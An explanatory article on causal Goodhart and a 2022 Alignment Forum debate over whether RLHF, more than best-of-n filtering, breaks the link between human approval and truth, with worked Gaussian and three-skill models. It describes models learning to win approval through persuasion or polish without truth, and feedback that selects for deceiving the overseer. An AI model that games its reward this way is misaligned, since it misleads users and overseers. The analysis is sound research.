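# Causal Goodhart: how optimising a proxy reward can break its correlation with true value

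## What causal Goodhart means

Causal Goodhart is one way a measure can stop tracking what it stands for. It happens when two quantities are correlated and someone who wants more of the first, but can only observe the second, raises the second without changing the first. This breaks a correlation that was real beforehand. In AI safety, the idea matters for language models that developers train on human approval. Approval usually goes with what people want from an answer, which is truth and usefulness, but an answer can also win approval in other ways.

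An everyday example from the EA Forum is a university that promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish. The number of papers is the *proxy*, U, and the worth of the research is the *true value*, V. The committee that counts the papers is the *overseer*, and the spread of publication records before it began counting is the *base distribution*. Suppose that in the base distribution, the researchers who published most also did the best work on average. Once promotion depends on the count, a researcher can split one paper into three incomplete ones, which triples U but leaves V the same or lower.

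### Goodhart's law and its four types

Causal Goodhart is one form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Hoskin in 1996, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*.

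Neither wording explains why the collapse happens. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant (2017) proposed that there are at least four mechanisms and illustrated each with height and basketball.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. In the notation Garrabrant uses in MIRI's *New paper*, the proxy U equals the true value V plus noise X. Selecting for a large U gives a large V but also a large X, so V predictably falls a little short of U. For example, height helps in basketball, but the best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Garrabrant regards this type as the most benign and the hardest to avoid. The option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet.

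*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy takes a value far outside the ordinary range, where its usual relation to the true value may no longer hold. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball.

*Causal* Goodhart requires a proxy that correlates with the goal without causing it, so intervening on the proxy may fail to change the goal. In Garrabrant's example, a person who wants to be taller notices that height correlates with basketball skill and takes up basketball. Height is the goal here and skill is the proxy, whereas height is the proxy in the other three examples.

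In *adversarial* Goodhart, optimising a proxy gives a second agent a reason to make high proxy values coincide with its own goal. If the proxy is height, for example, aspiring professionals might lie about theirs.

### Conditioning and intervening

Causal Goodhart depends on the difference between looking at cases where the proxy happens to be high (*conditioning*) and changing the process to make it high (*intervening*). Two small causal graphs show this difference. In them, an arrow means "causes" and Z is a third variable.

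```
V causes U:              V ──► U ◄── other causes of U

Z causes both:     V ◄── Z ──► U ◄── other causes of U
```

In the basketball example, V is height, U is skill, and practice is one of the other causes of U. Suppose a scout wants tall people but has only a list of skill ratings. If the scout picks names from the top of the list, which is conditioning on skill, those people will be taller than average, because height is part of the reason they rank highly. If the scout instead coaches a random group until their ratings match, they will be no taller than before. The average of V among cases where U happens to equal u, written E[V | U = u], rises with u. The average of V when somebody sets U to u through its other causes, written E[V | do(U = u)], is just E[V], the population average.

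The second graph is closer to the case of a language model. Let Z be an author's care and knowledge. Careful, knowledgeable authors write pages that read well (U) and are correct (V), so a reader who picks well-written pages will on average get more accurate ones. But an editor who polishes the prose of a bad page raises U without correcting the errors, so V stays the same.

Intervening does not always do harm. In the first graph, changing V also changes U, and in the second, changing Z changes both. If U caused V, intervening on U would be the right thing to do. The harm comes only when an intervention changes U through its other causes, and someone who sees only the correlation cannot tell which route an intervention will take.

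Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the problem goes away when one samples a world in which the proxy is high instead of intervening to raise it. The other three types of Goodhart remain. His main remedy is therefore to use proxy values only to choose among existing options, where possible. For example, picking one of several algorithms by its results on some test inputs cannot lead to causal Goodhart, because the choice does not change how any of the algorithms performs. Where this is not possible, he advised checking that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on the proxy.

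He did not think causal Goodhart mattered much for AI. Most of the human examples he could think of sounded silly to him, such as eating caviar to become rich, and he wrote that he could not think of a good AI example. He thought that most AI systems did not act in the kind of environment where the problem would arise, and that where they did, the error was easy to avoid.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sets out the scheme more formally and defines the causal type more widely. It describes a *regulator* who has a goal but can act only on a metric. In the simplest case, the regulator sets a threshold and admits only states of the world whose metric exceeds it. This selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects. A causal effect requires the regulator to act on the system in a way that changes how the metric relates to the goal. This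 can happen even if the regulator was right about everything beforehand. For example, someone who sites windmills using a perfectly accurate model of wind speeds can build so many that they slow the wind and make the model inaccurate.

They distinguish three places where the intervention can land:

- On a shared cause of goal and metric. A teacher trains general test-taking skill, on which the scores of two correlated tests both depend. Both scores may go up, but whatever correlation remains comes from other factors and is probably weaker, so pushing harder along the same line gains less.
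- On an intermediary between goal and metric. The regulator fixes a variable in the chain that leads from one to the other. The metric can rise while the goal stays where it was, and the two become independent.
- On the metric itself. A teacher changes the grades. Nobody has learned anything, and the grades no longer measure learning.

The first of these is much milder than the other two, because the goal may well improve. Only the intermediary and the direct manipulation match Garrabrant's original picture of a proxy that rises without the goal.

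Manheim and Garrabrant also remark that the types often occur together, and causal Goodhart is particularly hard to separate from the adversarial type. In the supposed colonial episode behind the phrase "cobra effect", British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to kill them. The case is adversarial because the breeders had their own goal, but they also found a cause of the metric that the authorities had not considered, so Manheim and Garrabrant describe it as a form of causal Goodhart as well. The researcher who cuts one paper into three is also an example of both types.

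### Training on approval, and selecting by it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, adjusts a model's weights so that its outputs score higher on human approval. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to train a summariser in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their *base model*, the model from which reinforcement learning starts, was a language model they had trained to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They sampled summaries from several sources, asked hired labellers to pick the better of two, and trained a second network to predict those choices. They then used a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, to change the summariser's weights so that its summaries scored highly on the second network. The cycle can run again on fresh samples.

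The second network is the *reward model*. It takes a post and a summary and returns a number r. The predicted chance that a labeller prefers summary A to summary B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a lead of one point means a predicted preference of about 73%. Training lowers the average of −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the recorded comparisons. The reward model is therefore a proxy for the labellers' judgement, which is itself a proxy for the quality of the summary. On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with Stiennon and colleagues 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). That is reassuring for short summaries of Reddit posts, which anyone can check against the post, but it is little evidence about questions whose answers the labeller doesn't know.

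The *KL penalty* is a charge for moving away from the base model. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard definition:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)], summed over all outputs x.

Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty of β ln [π(y) / π₀(y)] from the score of each summary y, where π is the model being trained, π₀ is the base model and β is a weight that the developer chooses. A summary that has become ten times as likely as it was under the base model therefore has a penalty of 2.3β. Averaged over the trained model's outputs, the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the base model, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. They added it to keep the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and to keep its outputs close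 to those the reward model was trained on. A small β allows the optimisation to go far, and at β = 0 the objective does not penalise moving away from the base model.

*Filtering* does not change the model's weights. In its usual form, *best-of-n*, the developer draws n outputs from the base model, scores each with the proxy and keeps the highest-scoring one. The proxy affects only which output is kept, not the distribution of outputs the base model produces. In terms of the causal graphs, this is approximately conditioning.

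Even so, the outputs that survive the choice follow a different distribution from the base model's, and researchers commonly put the distance between the two at

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Each output has a rank t, the share of the base distribution that scores lower. For a single draw, t is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The highest of n draws has a rank below t with probability tⁿ, so its density is n·tⁿ⁻¹, which is also the ratio of the two densities. The KL divergence is the average of the log of this ratio, ln(n·tⁿ⁻¹), over the highest of n draws. For that draw, ln t averages −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

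The distance grows slowly with n, from about 0.2 nats at n = 2 to 3.6 at n = 100. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reached about 6 nats with n = 1,000 and needed n = 60,000 to reach about 10. Reaching 30 nats would take roughly 3 × 10¹³ draws for every answer, which is impractical.

Strictly, the formula gives only an upper bound. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) disproved the equality with a model that has only two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n is, the best-of-n distribution can move at most ln 2, about 0.69 nats, from the base distribution, because it can do no more than make the better output certain. The formula already gives 1.4 nats at n = 10. The gap arises when the same output appears more than once among the n draws. If no single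 output has a probability above δ, and n²δ is much smaller than 1, the formula is nearly exact. Long free-form answers will often meet that condition for moderate n, because there are so many possible answers.

### The argument of December 2022

Five years after Garrabrant had failed to think of a good AI example, a researcher who writes as davidad proposed one. A post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, prompted it. In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, posted on 14 December 2022, Buck Shlegeris (2022) tried to separate several questions that people tend to run together. He was not enthusiastic about RLHF with unaided human judges. When the overseer is wrong about an answer, he wrote, the feedback actively selects for deceiving the overseer. But he did not think RLHF was worse than other ways of getting useful work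 out of a language model, such as careful prompting, or generating 100 outputs and having another model choose the best. He wrote that many commenters disagreed, but that he had not heard a compelling argument from them.

Davidad replied with an argument in four steps and asked where it fell flat:

1. Human feedback is systematically wrong. People approve of an impressive-looking confabulation much more than of "I don't know".
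2. A model trained to predict Internet text preserves some of the correlations in that text between the features that raters go by (an answer looks well reasoned) and the features those stand for (it is coherent, and it agrees with other information in the corpus).
3. Reinforcement learning applies pressure that breaks these correlations in favour of the proxies.
4. Filtering the finished outputs preserves the correlations, so an answer that passes the filter is more likely to have the qualities that people thought they were selecting for.

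Steps three and four apply Garrabrant's test to language models. Filtering selects samples from a world that already exists, so by the test it should be free of causal Goodhart, while reinforcement learning changes the process that makes the text. Erik Jenner, another commenter under Shlegeris's post, explained how this change might do damage. He treated the computation inside the model as a causal graph, so that changing the weights is an intervention on it. If somewhat separate mechanisms produce truth and high ratings, training could strengthen the mechanism for ratings without strengthening the one for truth. Jenner did not expect to find two cleanly separable circuits. He also said that when he first agreed with davidad that RLHF was worse, he had not considered how a KL penalty affects the result of training, and that he was now much less sure.

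Davidad distinguished three judgements of an answer: the score from a learned network, a human rater's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the verdict a whole research group would reach on that one answer with unlimited time and assistance. The network's score can be a poor proxy for the human rating, but he was worried about the human rating as a proxy for the group's verdict. An experiment that compares a reward model only with its labellers therefore tests his claim indirectly.

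Shlegeris accepted the first two steps. He was unsure about the third and fourth, though he thought it plausible that davidad was right. His first model suggested otherwise. With a KL penalty, the ideal result of reinforcement learning is the base distribution with extra weight on the answers the overseer likes, and he could not see why that should generally produce more causal Goodhart than best-of-n does. He was not satisfied with this argument because it relied on the penalty, and he wanted one that would hold without it. He later said that which method does worse at a given level of reward depends on the joint distribution of the overseer's score and the true value, and that without further assumptions there is no particular reason to expect reinforcement learning to do worse.

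Before he accepted the causal point, Jenner raised a different doubt. Strong enough filtering can also destroy a correlation, through extremal Goodhart, so filtering may seem safer only because nobody filters hard enough to satisfy raters as well as a trained model does. Davidad thought extremal effects were unlikely here. He expected some of the answers people approve of most to be as useful as any answer can be, and others to be useless, so high approval would not by itself lower usefulness. Jenner was not convinced, because the answers raters find easiest to approve might be simple, and the simplest convincing answer might tend to be false.

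Davidad ultimately claimed that causal Goodhart is a huge problem for RLHF and no problem for "equally powerful filtering", though he added that he was not very optimistic about filtering as an alignment scheme either. Because the claim compares equally powerful methods, a fair test of steps three and four has to bring both methods to the same proxy score and then measure the true value. If the true value drops under reinforcement learning but not under filtering, davidad is right about that case. If it drops by as much under both, selection alone can produce the failure, and causal Goodhart does not explain it.

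## Two correlated quantities: selecting high scorers or shifting the score

A pair of correlated random numbers is enough to make this comparison. Erik Jenner proposed the example in the comments under Buck Shlegeris's post to clear up a misunderstanding. Another commenter, LawrenceC, thought Jenner meant that reinforcement learning can reach outputs the base model would never produce. He objected that a language model gives every string of text a nonzero probability, so sampling for long enough would find whatever training finds. Jenner replied that he meant instead that two methods can optimise the proxy equally hard and still get different results, because training might find a different way to score highly.

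In Jenner's example, X is the proxy and Y is the true value. They are jointly Gaussian with a positive but imperfect correlation, so each follows a bell curve and the average Y rises in a straight line with X. One way to get a high X is to draw 1,000 pairs and keep the pair with the highest X. The other is to change the parameters of the distribution so that a single draw typically has an X that only one draw in a thousand would have reached before. Jenner gave no figure for the correlation, so the numbers below assume 0.8, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both quantities.

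### Two ways to score 3.24

Under these assumptions,

Y = 0.8X + 0.6E,

where E is standard normal noise that is independent of X. The highest of 1,000 draws of X averages 3.24, so the Y that comes with it averages 0.8 × 3.24 = 2.59. The noise spreads the results out, but about two times in three Y will be between 1.9 and 3.3. An output with a Y of 2.59 is better than 99.5% of the base distribution.

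Now suppose someone adds 3.24 to the mean of X and changes nothing else. A single draw then scores 3.24 on average, as much as the winner of 1,000 draws did before, but Y still averages 0. An overseer who sees only the average score cannot tell the two results apart.

Within the shifted distribution, the correlation between X and Y is still 0.8, so outputs with higher scores still tend to have higher Y. But a given score now corresponds to a lower Y on average. At a score of 3.24, the average Y has fallen from 2.59 to 0. In an equal mix of old and new outputs, the correlation would be only 0.42.

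Moving X alone is just one of the changes that training could make, and Jenner's conclusion was that Y depends on which change it is. The same correlation of 0.8 can come from several causal structures, and the gain in Y differs between them:

| What training raises | Average Y when X averages 3.24 |
|---|---|
| X alone, through causes that do not affect Y | 0 |
| X, where X causes Y | 2.59 |
| A cause that affects X and Y equally | 3.24 |
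| Y, where Y causes X | 4.05 |

In the last row, each point of Y adds only 0.8 to X, so Y has to rise by 3.24 / 0.8 = 4.05. Selection gives 2.59 in all four cases, because its result depends only on the correlation and not on what causes what. So filtering is not always better for the true value than training, but it is more predictable. It avoids the poor result in the first row but also gives up the better results in the last two.

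This holds only if the correlation exists among the outputs that the filter chooses from. Suppose X and Y are correlated only because they share a cause, such as the care an author takes. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that X and Y are then uncorrelated among cases where the cause has the same value. They classify this as a problem for selection, not as causal Goodhart. Best-of-n draws all its candidates from a single prompt. If the prompt determines how careful the imitated author is, the best-written of 1,000 answers will be no more accurate on average than the others. Davidad's fourth step therefore works only if good writing and accuracy are correlated among answers to the same question, which a correlation across the Internet does not guarantee.

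### The four types in the same pair

The highest-scoring of 1,000 draws has, on average, a score X of 3.24 and a true value Y of 2.59. The shortfall of 0.65 is regressional Goodhart. With a million draws, X would average 4.86 and Y 3.89, so both the shortfall and the true value would be larger.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls *regressional Goodhart* the easiest type to correct and recommends Bayes's rule, which here means multiplying each score by 0.8 to estimate Y. This gives a fair estimate, but the same output still wins because every score shrinks by the same factor. The correction could change the winner if some ratings were less reliable than others. For example, a score of 3.2 from a rater whose scores correlate 0.5 with the truth implies a Y of 1.6, while a score of 3.0 from a rater with a correlation of 0.8 implies 2.4. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant also suggests looking for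 a proxy more tightly correlated with the goal, or choosing with one proxy and estimating the value of that choice with a second proxy whose errors are independent. Researchers do the latter when they set aside some data for testing.

Garrabrant's description of this type as benign depends on normal distributions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the Goodhart effect is very weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top values of the measure. A very high score is then stronger evidence of a large discrepancy than of a high goal value, and the highest scorer is no longer the best choice. This can happen through selection alone, without any change to how the scores are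 produced.

Garrabrant illustrates *extremal Goodhart* with two correlated normal quantities, removing every point outside a circle around the origin. If the radius is 4, the winner at first improves on both X and Y as the number of draws grows, roughly along the line Y = 0.8X, which meets the circle at X = 3.12 and Y = 2.50. Past this point, the winner can get a higher X only by moving around the edge, where Y is lower. Y cannot exceed 1.25 when X is 3.8, and it is 0 when X is 4. The decline is slow, since the winner reaches 3.8 only after tens of millions of draws. But in the limit, selection ends with the same Y as moving X alone, even though nobody has intervened on anything. A fall in the true value therefore does not by itself show that the failure was causal.

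*Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolating and extrapolating. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation leaves the familiar range. Garrabrant's remedies are regularisation, which penalises going too far from that range, and quantilization, which picks at random from a top fraction of the options instead of taking the best. A random pick from the top 1% of X has, on average, an X of about 2.7 and a Y of about 2, with or without the circle.

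*Causal Goodhart* means shifting X alone. Multiplying the score by 0.8 does not help, because that factor describes the base distribution. The predicted Y would be 2.59, while the real average is 0. Garrabrant's two remedies, selecting high scorers and checking the causes first, do help. A second rating would expose the problem only if whatever raised the first rating did not also raise the second.

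*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another agent. Suppose one in every hundred draws comes from a contributor who reports an X of 10 whatever the real figure is. The top scorer among 1,000 draws will almost certainly be one of these, and its expected Y is 0. Selecting from the list doesn't prevent this, because the false reports are already in it. Garrabrant suggested keeping the proxy secret, but he did not expect that to work against an adversary much more intelligent than its overseers.

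The agent doesn't need to lie, either. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus noise, and the agent favours states in which the noise multiplied by the agent's own goal is high. If the noise averages zero, this product is uncorrelated with the agent's goal over all the states. The regulator's selection makes the two correlated, because it keeps the states with a high metric, which tend to have a lot of noise. Among these states, a high product means that the agent gets what it wants.

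### From the pair to a neural network

Jenner's example matters for RLHF only if a weight update can act like the shift of X alone. His argument that it can relies on the model having partly separate mechanisms for truth and for high ratings, and the pair can represent both. Write the score as

X = 0.8Y + 0.6P,

where P is polish, meaning everything that wins approval without making the answer truer. Y and P are independent in the base distribution. If training raises only P, the score goes up and Y stays at 0.

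Shlegeris replied, without much confidence, that training would probably strengthen both mechanisms, but the one for ratings slightly more. He thought the result would not clearly differ from that of conditioning, though he said he would not be shocked to be wrong.

This is a reasonable answer for X and Y, because filtering selects for polish too. The highest scorer of 1,000 draws has a Y of 2.59 and a P of 1.94, and if the correlation between X and Y were below about 0.71, filtering would raise polish more than truth. Now suppose training takes small steps in whichever direction raises the average score fastest, and the averages of Y and P are equally easy to move. Each step then raises Y and P in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, the same ratio as filtering. When the average X reaches 3.24, the average Y is 2.59, the same value that filtering gives.

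If the two are not equally easy to move, the results differ. If each step moves P ten times as far as in the equal case, Y reaches only 0.61 by the time X reaches 3.24. If P barely moves, Y approaches 4.05, the best result in the table. Jenner and Shlegeris therefore disagree about how readily training changes each mechanism, which the correlation in the base distribution does not show. Polish may be easier to move, because a model can learn to sound confident about every question, while training on approval cannot easily teach it facts it never learned. Neither offered measurements, and Jenner said he was pretty unsure what kinds of parameter changes RLHF makes.

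### The dispute over extremal Goodhart

Filtering cannot shift X, but it can select outputs at the circular boundary. Jenner originally raised this objection to davidad, who replied that extremal Goodhart requires a boundary on which the highest possible score rules out the highest possible value. A circle meets this condition, but a square does not. If X and Y each have a separate limit of 4, which makes the boundary a square, outputs at the top of the X range have an average Y of about 3.1, compared with 0 on the circle. Davidad expected the boundary for approval and usefulness to be close to the square.

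With a square boundary, some top-scoring answers are good, but a filter returns whichever top scorers the model produces most often. Jenner worried that these would be simple, convincing and false. If raters favour such answers because they feel surer when judging them, a square boundary would not help much, because almost no answers would be in the corner where approval and usefulness are both highest.

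Davidad allowed for one exception. There may be truths about what is useful that people cannot be convinced of, and the most approved answers would then have to deny them. He was willing to accept such answers for the limited purpose of getting through the period in which AI poses an acute risk, because he thought few truths would be affected, but not from a system that would decide the whole long-run future.

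Jenner thought much depended on how hard one selects. If people do not need the single most compelling answer, he agreed with davidad. But he also thought filtering and RLHF might both be badly affected. In that case, RLHF might still be somewhat worse, but the difference would not matter in practice because the underlying problem would need solving either way.

In the discussion, davidad thought that extremal Goodhart was equally a problem for reinforcement learning and for conditioning. Rohin Shah, another commenter, disagreed. He wrote that if the causal and extremal types are mutually exclusive, he would expect conditioning to have the *stronger* extremal problem. Reinforcement learning can change the mechanism that produces the outputs so that high scores become ordinary, while conditioning can only get high scores by drawing increasingly extreme outputs from the old mechanism. This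 is a good argument against comparing the methods on causal Goodhart alone, because a method that avoids one type completely may be more exposed to another, and the user cares about the total loss in true value.

Shah's main point, though, was that the two types should not be treated as mutually exclusive, and this example supports him. After X alone has shifted, a typical output has an X of 3.24 and a Y of 0. In the base distribution, only about one in 130,000 outputs with that X has a Y so low, which is also why this shift requires more KL divergence than one that raises X and Y together. An intervention causes the failure, but the outputs are also far outside the ordinary range, as in extremal Goodhart.

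### Criticisms of the four types

Other critics have questioned whether all four types belong under one name. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a post replying to Garrabrant, argues that regressional Goodhart is not an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. In the plain Gaussian pair, each extra point of X goes with another 0.8 of Y on average, however high X already is. The correlation coefficient falls to about 0.33 among the top thousandth of scorers, but only because X varies so little there.

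The post would reserve the name for failures beyond those an imperfect correlation already implies. That would exclude the shortfall of 0.65 under selection but include the complete loss of the gain in Y when X moves alone. This boundary seems more useful for the argument about RLHF, since every method that relies on an imperfect proxy has the regressional shortfall.

The same post objects that "adversarial" is too broad, and that it refers to agents while at least the regressional and extremal types are statistical. This mix makes it hard to show that the categories do not overlap or that they cover every case. Its author had largely accepted the mixed definitions but still wanted to split up the adversarial type. Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant had already acknowledged that this type was less clear than the others. In later work on multi-agent systems, he concluded that all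 their failures are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, "adversarial" describes why a failure happened and the other three names describe how, so one case can have both kinds of label.

A rival scheme from the research group Convergence Analysis treats every type of Goodhart failure as causal. As Mateusz describes it in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, these failures all come from a mistaken picture of how an intervention, a target and a measurement affect one another. The mistake can be about which variables affect which (structure), the form of the relationship (function), or the noise (randomness). In the example of X and Y, someone who raises X in the belief that it causes Y has made a structural mistake, while someone who expects the line Y = 0.8X to continue past the circle has made a functional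 one.

This conflicts with Manheim and Garrabrant's claim that causal Goodhart can happen without any misunderstanding, as in their example of windmills that slow the wind. Mateusz replies to such cases that an intervention cannot, strictly speaking, break a causal diagram. If it seems to, the diagram left something out, which in this case would be the windmills' effect on the wind. The scheme also counts a disappointing result as a Goodhart failure only if the person would have acted differently with better knowledge. The regressional shortfall in the pair would not count, because the highest scorer was still the right choice.

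None of this is an agreed mathematical definition. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Manheim and Garrabrant with separating the cases "while not fully formalising the problem". Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, name causality as a central question in the effort to formalise it.

This disagreement affects how the experiments are read. Gao and colleagues describe causal Goodhart as a generalisation of the regressional type, in which *selecting* on a feature fails to raise the true score even though the two are correlated. By Garrabrant's test, a failure under selection cannot be causal, and in the Gaussian pair, selecting on X raises Y whatever the causal structure. Gao and colleagues also say that causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in their results, so on their account a curve of true score against proxy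 score would not by itself distinguish the two. They do not expect their models to be capable of the adversarial type.

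## A model with three competing skills: truth and persuasion

In Jenner's example, someone has to choose the harmful change, which shifts only the score. Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built a slightly larger example in which training for a high score leads to such a change without anyone choosing it. He posted it as a comment on Buck Shlegeris's post. The proxy is how persuasive an answer is, and the true value is how true it is.

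### The three skills

Their imaginary language model contains three skills. Skill A makes an answer both truer and more persuasive. Skill B makes it truer but has no effect on persuasion, and skill C makes it more persuasive but has no effect on truth. For each answer, the skills supply random amounts a, b and c. These come from independent normal distributions with positive means μA, μB and μC and standard deviations σA, σB and σC. Three weights, wA, wB and wC, determine how much each skill contributes. None of them is negative, and they sum to 1. The truth T and the persuasion P of an answer are then

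T = wA·a + wB·b

P = wA·a + wC·c

In terms of the earlier causal graphs, a is a shared cause of T and P, and c is another cause of P. The overseer can measure only P.

How true is an answer with a given persuasion score p? T and P are jointly normal, like the pair in Jenner's example, so the slope of average truth against persuasion is their covariance divided by the variance of P. T and P share only the term wA·a, so their covariance is wA²σA². The variance of P is wA²σA² + wC²σC². Dividing the first by the second gives

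slope = 1 / (1 + (wC·σC / wA·σA)²)

and therefore

E[T | P = p] = E[T] + slope × (p − E[P]),

where E[T] = wA·μA + wB·μB and E[P] = wA·μA + wC·μC. The slope is positive whenever wA is above 0, which Marks assumes because truth and persuasion were correlated in the training text. In this model, then, filtering for persuasion always raises truth on average.

### A worked case

Suppose the weights all start at one third, A and B have a mean of 1, C has a mean of 2, and the standard deviations are all 1. The base model's answers then average 1 for persuasion and 0.67 for truth, and the slope is 0.5.

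Suppose also that training can change the weights but not the skills. Average persuasion is wA + 2wC, which is highest when all the weight is on C. The trained model has an average persuasion of 2, and every answer has a truth of exactly 0. Because truth doesn't vary, its correlation with persuasion is undefined, whereas in Jenner's example the correlation persisted within the shifted distribution.

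Stopping early does not help much. If each step changes the weights to raise average persuasion as fast as possible, training first moves weight from B to C and leaves A's weight unchanged. When B's weight reaches zero, persuasion has risen to 1.67 and truth has halved to 0.33. After that, training moves A's weight to C as well.

Filtering to the same persuasion score gives a very different result. Answers with a P of 2 have an average truth of 0.67 + 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 1.17. The standard deviation of P is 0.47, so a score of 2 is 2.12 standard deviations above average, and about one answer in 59 scores that high. That is affordable, but the cost rises very quickly if C is more persuasive:

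| Mean of C, and persuasion after training | Truth after training | Truth after filtering to the same persuasion | Answers that score this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.17 | 1 in 59 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.50 | 1 in 4,900 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.83 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 5 | 0 | 2.17 | 1 in 10 billion |

Marks estimated that filtering would require roughly exp(μC²) answers. In this case, the trained model's average score is √2 × (μC − ½) standard deviations above the base model's average. The chance that a normal draw is more than z standard deviations above average falls roughly as exp(−z²/2), which here is exp(−(μC − ½)²). Davidad's claim was about "equally powerful filtering", but in the last row a filter that powerful would require too many answers to be feasible. Marks pointed out that if we wanted persuasion for its own sake, the same example would show how filtering can be uncompetitive.

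Training is sometimes better for truth than filtering. If the mean of C were 0.5, training would put all the weight on A, and both persuasion and truth would average 1. Filtering to the same persuasion would give a truth of 0.92. The outcome of training is also very sensitive to small differences. As the mean of C goes from just below 1 to just above 1, the trained model's truth drops from 1 to 0, while the truth of equally persuasive filtered answers stays at about 0.83.

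### Causes and correlations

Marks's main point was that reinforcement learning amplifies a skill according to how much it causes high reward, while filtering depends only on how the skill correlates with high reward.

In the worked case, filtering keeps the answers for which A and C both happened to do unusually well. Among answers with a persuasion of 2, the average a is 2.5 instead of 1, the average c is 3.5 instead of 2, and the average b is still 1. A and C gain the same amount because they vary by the same amount. Training responds to C being twice as persuasive on average, but filtering does not.

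Suppose C always supplied 2. It would still cause most of the persuasion, but it could not correlate with the score because it would never vary. All the extra persuasion in the filtered answers would come from A, and their average truth would be 1.67. Training would still put all the weight on C.

### Is the result built in?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, replied that the gap comes from a capability limit in the model. The weights must sum to 1, he wrote, so the model cannot raise truth and persuasion at the same time. Filtering can do better because it draws many answers and picks the best.

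This is not quite right at the start of the worked case. Weights of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on C would raise persuasion from 1 to 1.2 and truth from 0.67 to 0.8. But changing the weights can raise both only a little, because average truth and average persuasion always sum to 2 − wB, which is at most 2. A model with an average persuasion of 2 must therefore have an average truth of 0. For the filtered answers, the two sum to 3.17, which no choice of weights can match.

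Marks called his example a dressed-up version of a classic story in which all of a limited resource goes to whatever raises the proxy most efficiently. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a formal version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. A resource constraint links the attributes, so lowering any one of them leaves room to raise another. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resource to raise the proxy.

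Truth is lost in this way when C is the better persuader. When A is, the assumption behind the proof fails because giving up truth no longer increases persuasion. Truth is then preserved even though it is not part of the proxy.

Marks replied to Christiano by separating three limits that the example had combined. The first limits which output distributions the network can represent. His hypothetical network can only blend three fixed distributions, so it could not match the filtered distribution, or the optimum of training with a KL penalty, even if the weights could be any real numbers. This did not worry him much, since he doubted that a real network would match the penalised optimum very well either. The second limits how good the base model's skills are, and the third limits how much influence each skill can have at once.

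Marks was most nervous about the third, because he had no idea how far a real model's capabilities trade off against one another. If each weight in the worked case could be anything from 0 to 1 regardless of the others, training would no longer destroy truth. It would raise A and C to 1, and nothing would push B up or down. Persuasion would average 3 and truth 1.33, twice its starting value. Filtering to the same persuasion would still give more truth, 1.67, but only about one answer in 90,000 would qualify.

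Christiano was also most nervous about how the example handles the last two limits, because this handling seemed to lead directly to the conclusion that fine-tuning always trades truth for persuasion while conditioning can improve both. He thought that, without a KL penalty, the comparison would depend on the details of gradient descent. In practice, the two methods seemed quite similar to him, and he was not sure which would perform better.

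### Do skills compete in real networks?

Marks made the skills compete because he had an intuition, which he thought many people shared, that a pretrained model's many capabilities in some sense compete to control its output. The model cannot imitate an economist writing an excellent paper and, at the same time, a deceptive agent that writes economics papers as a means to some other end. Whichever capability scores best on the proxy takes control. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) later proposed a related idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant.

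Two experiments with mathematics problems test whether skills compete in this way. Both rewarded correct answers, so the proxy matched the true value, and the experiments are evidence only about competition between skills.

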